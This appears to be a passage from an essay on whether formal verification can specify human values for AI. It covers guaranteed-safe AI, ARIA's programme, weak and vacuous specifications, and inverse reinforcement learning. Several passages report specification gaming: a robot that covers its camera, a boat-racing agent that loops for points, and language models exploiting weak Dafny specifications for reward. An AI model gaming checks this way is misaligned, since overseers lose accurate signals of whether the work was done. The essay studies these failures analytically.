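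The kernel checked every step of the proofs, so the 125 theorems hold whether Claude or Benzmüller wrote them. But the kernel cannot check whether Benzmüller's definition of a modal ultrafilter captures what Odifreddi and Gomes meant by "ultrafilter". Benzmüller argues in prose that the definition gives the classical notion at each world, and readers have to judge that argument themselves.

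## What the failures imply for specifying human values to AI systems

Some researchers want to use tools like Isabelle to prove that AI systems are safe. A program would check each proof, but people would still have to define "safe". If the definition had to cover everything people care about, they would be writing axioms for a value predicate, as Mally and Gödel did.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named a family of such proposals in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that tests can reveal faults in an AI system but cannot show that none remain. A guarantee needs three components.

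- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a method of proving that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct, or of limiting the probability that it does not.

For a self-driving car, the specification might be that the car never hits a pedestrian. The world model would describe how fast the car can stop and how pedestrians may move, and the verifier would prove that the car always leaves enough room to stop. Without a world model, we could prove only facts about the car's outputs, such as that it brakes whenever its camera reports a pedestrian.

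A mistake in the world model weakens the guarantee. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a system with a proof covering 1,000 steps has at least a 37% chance of staying safe, according to a formula from Dalrymple and colleagues (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.37). Yu (2026) adds in *Towards Safe World Models* that errors in what a system observes or remembers can also lead to unsafe decisions, even when its predictions are accurate.

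Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. At level 2, people write the specification in ordinary language and an AI system interprets it. At level 3, they write formulas by hand for a few limited properties. A level 7 specification "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". Only the highest levels require anything like axioms for "good".

### From gatekeepers to secure software

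Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a £59 million programme on these ideas, which Dalrymple initially directed. In its original 2024 thesis, the programme aimed for an agreement that powerful AI systems should act in the world only through "gatekeepers" that would verify their safety.

The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary AI models were improving faster than he had expected, so there was less reason to pay a team to develop special ones. His successor, Nora Ammann, published a new thesis in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme now concentrates on tools for writing and checking proofs, with cybersecurity as the first application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight security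 projects, with £22 million in total, on problems such as containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android devices. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still lists guaranteed safety as a priority, but notes that a guarantee may cover only some parts of a system.

None of the security projects needs a definition of "good". But Ammann expects that as AI systems write more of the proofs, people will have to put more of their trust in the specifications. These contain choices about which risks are acceptable and whose interests matter more, and she lists combining many people's preferences as an open problem.

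Arrow's theorem shows that a method for choosing among specifications cannot satisfy all four of his conditions if it uses only people's rankings. Ammann suggests quantitative bargaining, which avoids the theorem because it can account for how much each person has at stake. But choosing a bargaining rule is itself a value judgement, like choosing between total welfare and the welfare of the worst-off person.

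### A correct proof of too little

Engineers have measured how often specifications of ordinary programs are faulty. Comparing those faults with the ones in Mally's and Gödel's axioms is reasoning by analogy, but both involve the same logic.

In the programming language Dafny, a specification has a precondition, which restricts the inputs, and a postcondition, which restricts the outputs. A verifier then tries to prove that the program gives an acceptable output for every permitted input. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) describes a program that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that nobody has to take too large a step. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with a maximum step of 1, it returns 462. But the postcondition requires only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 also passes. The program that always returns 0 is an unintended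 satisfier, like the dishonest Ben in the model of Gödel's axioms.

Silva and colleagues call a specification *weak* if it allows more than one output for some permitted input, and *strong* if it always allows exactly one. They examined 3,910 specifications from two research benchmarks and found 3,323 (85%) weak. Among the single-program files of one benchmark, 70.2% of the specifications labeled "strong" were weak.

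Some specifications allow several answers on purpose, as when someone asks for any route under ten kilometres, so these figures do not show that 85% of the specifications were mistakes. A strong specification can also be wrong. "The answer is 0" allows exactly one answer for every ladder, usually the wrong one. Mally's axioms similarly determine what ought to be the case completely, given the facts, by making it the same as what is the case.

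Software in real use has had the same problem. Silva and colleagues describe an earlier study of IronFleet, a verified system for coordinating several computers. The program carried out each request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. When the researchers switched off the code that removes duplicate requests, the faulty program still passed verification. If the requests were bank transfers, a customer could pay the same bill twice even though the software provably met its specification.

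### Contradictory specifications

The effect of a contradiction depends on where it occurs. Suppose the postcondition for a program that calculates drug doses is "the dose is above 20 milligrams and below 10 milligrams". No program can satisfy it, so the engineers will soon notice that something is wrong.

Now suppose the precondition contradicts itself, as in "if the patient weighs more than 80 kilograms and less than 60 kilograms, the dose is safe". Every program satisfies this, including one that always prescribes a lethal dose, because no patient meets the precondition. Engineers call such success *vacuous*. The contradiction in Gödel's manuscript arose in the same way, from a property that nothing has.

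A system can also satisfy a specification vacuously, even when the specification contains no contradiction. *LASA* (2025) gives the example of "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which is true of a system that never receives a request. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), researchers published an efficient test for this kind of fault in 2001, and commercial verification tools now include such tests as standard.

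Silva and colleagues test for contradictory assumptions by adding a plainly false statement at the end and running the verifier again. If the verifier proves that statement, the assumptions contradict each other. If it doesn't, they may still be contradictory, because it cannot find every proof.

In guaranteed safe AI, a contradiction is most dangerous in the world model, because an inconsistent world model would let us prove that any AI system is safe.

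Many AI systems learn from a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. A reward function cannot be contradictory in this way. If one part rewards speed and another penalises noise, we can still add the numbers. The result may be a bad compromise, but it does not make every action equally acceptable.

### When a system chooses the satisfier

A logician who finds that Ben satisfies Gödel's axioms can report the result, but a machine that acts on a specification has to choose one of the ways to satisfy it. Its other objectives may lead it to choose a bad one.

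Suppose Ann tells a cleaning robot that its camera must show no dust on the floor by six o'clock, and the robot is built to finish as quickly as possible.

| Method | Time needed | Meets the specification? | Acceptable to Ann? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum the floor | 40 minutes | yes | yes |
| Push the dust under the rug | 5 minutes | yes | no |
| Cover the camera | 10 seconds | yes | no |

If the robot chose at random, it would clean the floor a third of the time. But it picks the fastest option, so it always covers the camera. If Ann forbids that, it pushes the dust under the rug. Each new rule excludes one satisfier, just as the judgement that honesty is positive excluded Ben. The robot then picks the fastest one left.

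The robot chooses badly because the shortcuts happen to be faster than cleaning. If vacuuming were the fastest method, the same weak specification would do no harm. An optimising system may therefore meet a specification in the way its designers would least want whenever a requirement they left out would make the task slower or more expensive.

Dalrymple and colleagues connect this problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. They recommend specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep trying to raise its score. Ann's specification already has this feature, but the trouble comes from the robot's separate aim of saving time.

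In an early example from machine learning, a system trained to get a high score in a boat-racing game found a bug that let it score by crashing round in circles instead of finishing the course. Tan (2026) measured something similar with formal proofs in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. He trained language models to write Dafny programs and rewarded them when the verifier accepted the result. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan found that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. He removed the vulnerable tasks and trained the models again, this time letting them revise their work after seeing the verifier's response. The share of programs that passed rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Since both the tasks and the training had changed, we cannot tell from these figures how much of the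 first improvement came from exploiting weak specifications.

In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple said that a proof checker's feedback is much harder to exploit than test results, because a proof has to cover every case. That is true of a program that passes its tests by memorising the answers, but a proof doesn't help when the specification is too weak in every case, as Tan's results show.

Engineers can look for such weaknesses before they train or deploy a system. *SWE-Proof* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried to write wrong programs that satisfied a specification. Of its twenty attempts, nineteen reached the verifier, and none of those succeeded. An earlier version of the specification had failed under this kind of attack. The paper warns against repairing a specification one clause at a time, because the same sort of wrong program tends to return in a slightly different form. As with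 a model finder, a failed search is evidence only about the programs tried.

### Inferring values from behaviour

If people cannot write down what they value, a machine might be able to work it out by watching them. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of finding a reward function that explains an expert's behaviour, assuming the expert is trying to maximise it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that they wanted to model how people and animals learn and to build machines that behave successfully.

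Many reward functions explain the same behaviour. For example, if every action has the same reward, any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward function under which an expert's behaviour beats every alternative by a clear margin. This gives an answer, but the expert's real preferences may be less clear-cut.

Even a large amount of data on a skilled person's behaviour cannot fully determine the rewards behind it. Suppose we add 5 points to each step of Ann's walk that begins in the park and subtract 5 points (slightly less if later rewards count for less) from each step that ends there. Whenever she steps into the park, the points she loses cancel the points she gains on the next step. All her routes from a given starting point keep the same ranking, so she behaves as before. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that behaviour in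 one environment cannot rule out changes of this kind.

The difference matters if someone moves the paths so that the same steps lead elsewhere. Then the points may no longer cancel, and a robot that had learned the altered reward function could choose a bad route. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2022 result that watching Ann in several suitably different environments can solve this problem. But this still assumes we know how her choices depend on what she wants.

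### One choice with three explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption. They explain behaviour by combining a reward function with a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. A planner can include any kind of bias or mistake.

Suppose Ann always chooses tea over coffee. Here are three explanations.

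| Ann is | Value of tea | Value of coffee | Her planner | What to bring her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rational | 1 | 0 | take the better drink | tea |
| anti-rational | 0 | 1 | take the worse drink | coffee |
| indifferent | 0 | 0 | take tea, whatever it is worth | either |

All three explanations predict the same choice. Watching Ann choose between other drinks does not help us distinguish between them, because we can extend each one to cover any behaviour. The anti-rational explanation reverses both the values and the planner, and the two changes cancel. The indifferent explanation makes the planner a list of everything Ann does.

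The indifferent planner also works with any other values, because it ignores them. Every reward function is therefore compatible with everything Ann does, even if we know what she would do in every situation. If we choose a drink for her without further assumptions, we may be completely wrong. Tossing a coin would lose half the possible value on average, whether she prefers tea or coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that no strategy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible loss.

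Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem closely parallels the problems with the value axioms, although it does not depend on the parallel. The anti-rational explanation resembles Smith's permutation problem, in which "right" is swapped with "wrong" and "reasonable" with "perverse". The rational explanation, in its general form, gives a reward of 1 to whatever Ann does and 0 to everything else, so what she ought to do is the same as what she does. This is Mally's collapse for one person. Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of David Hume's principle that no "ought" follows from an "is" without extra assumptions.

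### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer a simple one. It seems simpler to suppose that Ann likes tea than that she hates it and always chooses badly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not solve the problem. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

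1. Suppose the shortest program that predicts everything Ann does is a million characters long.
2. Any explanation of her behaviour also lets us predict it. Apart from a few characters for applying the planner to the rewards, it cannot be shorter than a million characters.
3. We can turn the prediction program into the indifferent explanation by adding a line that makes every reward zero. This explanation is therefore almost as short as any explanation can be. The same is true of the one that rewards whatever she does.
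4. A sensible explanation also has to distinguish Ann's mistakes from her real preferences, and the prediction program does not contain this information. The sensible explanation is therefore probably longer.

The last step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that one person's judgements can change with the order of the questions. They do prove that reversing both the values and the planner of the sensible explanation makes it hardly any longer. Simplicity therefore cannot tell us whether Ann likes what we think she likes or the exact opposite. (The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since we could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single character.)

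A fair objection to the example is that nobody seriously thinks Ann is anti-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people understand one another fairly well. They conclude that we must share "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what mistakes they tend to make, and that a machine would need some of these too.

It is easy to assume that people are not perfectly perverse, but harder to decide how to interpret someone who smokes every day and says she wants to stop. She may want to smoke, or she may want to stop but lack the willpower. Mistaken beliefs create further possibilities, since Ann may choose tea only because she wrongly thinks the coffee is decaffeinated. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much an agent's behaviour leaves uncertain about its world model and its rewards.

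*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests collecting behaviour on tasks where we know the rewards. We could watch Ann play chess, where we know she is trying to win, and learn what her mistakes look like. The normative assumption is then that she makes similar mistakes elsewhere. This is plausible for forgetfulness, but less so for smoking, since chess involves no comparable temptation. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes a different assumption by allowing people to improve with practice while the machine watches them.

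### Alternatives to a complete specification

Most guarantees do not require a definition of "good", so engineers can begin with narrower properties. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right password, and DNA synthesis machines that cannot produce certain pathogens. Someone has to list the pathogens, but verification does not require an account of why they are bad. Starting with such properties is the most convincing of the alternatives, and ARIA's programme has moved in the same direction.

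A system can obey every rule on a list of prohibitions and still do harm that the list does not mention. A machine that is switched off also trivially satisfies such a list. If we want the machine to be useful, we have to specify what it should achieve as well as what it should avoid. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that in one of them, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to tasks being completed safely.

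Another option is to leave the machine uncertain about the objective. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a person and a machine play a game in which both receive the same reward but only the person knows what earns it. Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to Ann wanting tea or coffee. The right drink earns a reward of 1, the wrong one earns 0, and asking her first reduces the reward by 0.1. Guessing has an expected reward of 0.5, and asking first has 0.9. If the robot were certain which drink she wanted, it would have no reason to ask, because asking would only lower its expected reward.

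But Ann's answer is also behaviour, so the robot needs an assumption about how her answers depend on her preferences. If it assumed she was anti-rational, it would bring her coffee whenever she asked for tea. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulties of learning rewards apply here too. Uncertainty about her preferences helps only if the robot considers the right possibilities. If it has never considered that Ann might mind a scalding drink, it will not ask about the temperature.

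Engineers can also verify a system against several specifications at once. One might exclude covering the camera and another pushing dust under the rug, so a robot that had to meet both would clean the floor. This fails if every specification has the same gap, and if the specifications conflict, no system can meet them all.

Learning values from people's judgements supplies verdicts on particular cases, which Gödel's axioms lacked. However, the verdicts people agree on don't settle the disputed cases, and a machine may have to act in those. Dalrymple and colleagues add that we usually cannot tell what a learned reward function contains by reading it. Even if we could prove that a system maximised such a function, we would still not know which values it was following.

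The remaining alternative is to state values in ordinary language. The advantage over Mally's and Gödel's systems is that nobody has to add an axiom to connect "cruel" with "bad", because a language model has already learned the connection from the texts it was trained on. The disadvantage is that we can't prove much about a rule stated this way, because its meaning depends on how the model interprets it.

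Some systems combine the two approaches. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes RoboGuard, which uses a trusted language model to translate safety rules into formulas for the robot's situation. A program then makes the robot's plan comply with those formulas. The proof of compliance covers only the formulas, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* warns that such translations are often grammatical but wrong. Ordinary language therefore seems better for telling a system what we want than for guaranteeing that it will comply.

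### Where the analogy breaks down

Mally and Gödel were trying to define value words, so anything their axioms wrongly included or excluded counted against them. A safety specification is easier to write because it can be a sufficient condition for safety, which excludes everything dangerous but may also exclude some harmless behaviour. A walking-pace speed limit for a robot, for example, can rule out safe movements and be inconvenient without being faulty, because it isn't meant to define "safe".

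Reinterpretation is also less of a threat to a rule such as a car's speed limit. "Positive" could mean "true of Ben" because nothing outside the axioms gave the word a meaning, whereas a car's sensors connect "speed" to the movement of its wheels. A faulty sensor can break this connection, but we can test sensors. Unintended interpretations become a problem again only when a specification contains a word such as "harm" and leaves its meaning to axioms or to a learned component.

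The collapses do not carry over automatically either, since they depend on particular axioms that a safety specification does not need, but they would be serious if they occurred. Under Mally's axioms, whatever happens ought to happen, so a program that reported a violation whenever something happened that ought not to happen would never report anything. Modal collapse would undermine a kind of specification that Ammann proposes, which limits the probability of harm relative to what it would have been if the system had done nothing. If every truth were necessary, a system that acted could not have done nothing, so there would be no alternative to compare.

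Engineers also have better tools for finding mistakes than Mally did. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could criticise proposed specifications and search for cases in which two of them give different verdicts. Such a search could have alerted Ann to the rug and the camera before she switched the robot on, though she would still have had to decide which verdict was right.
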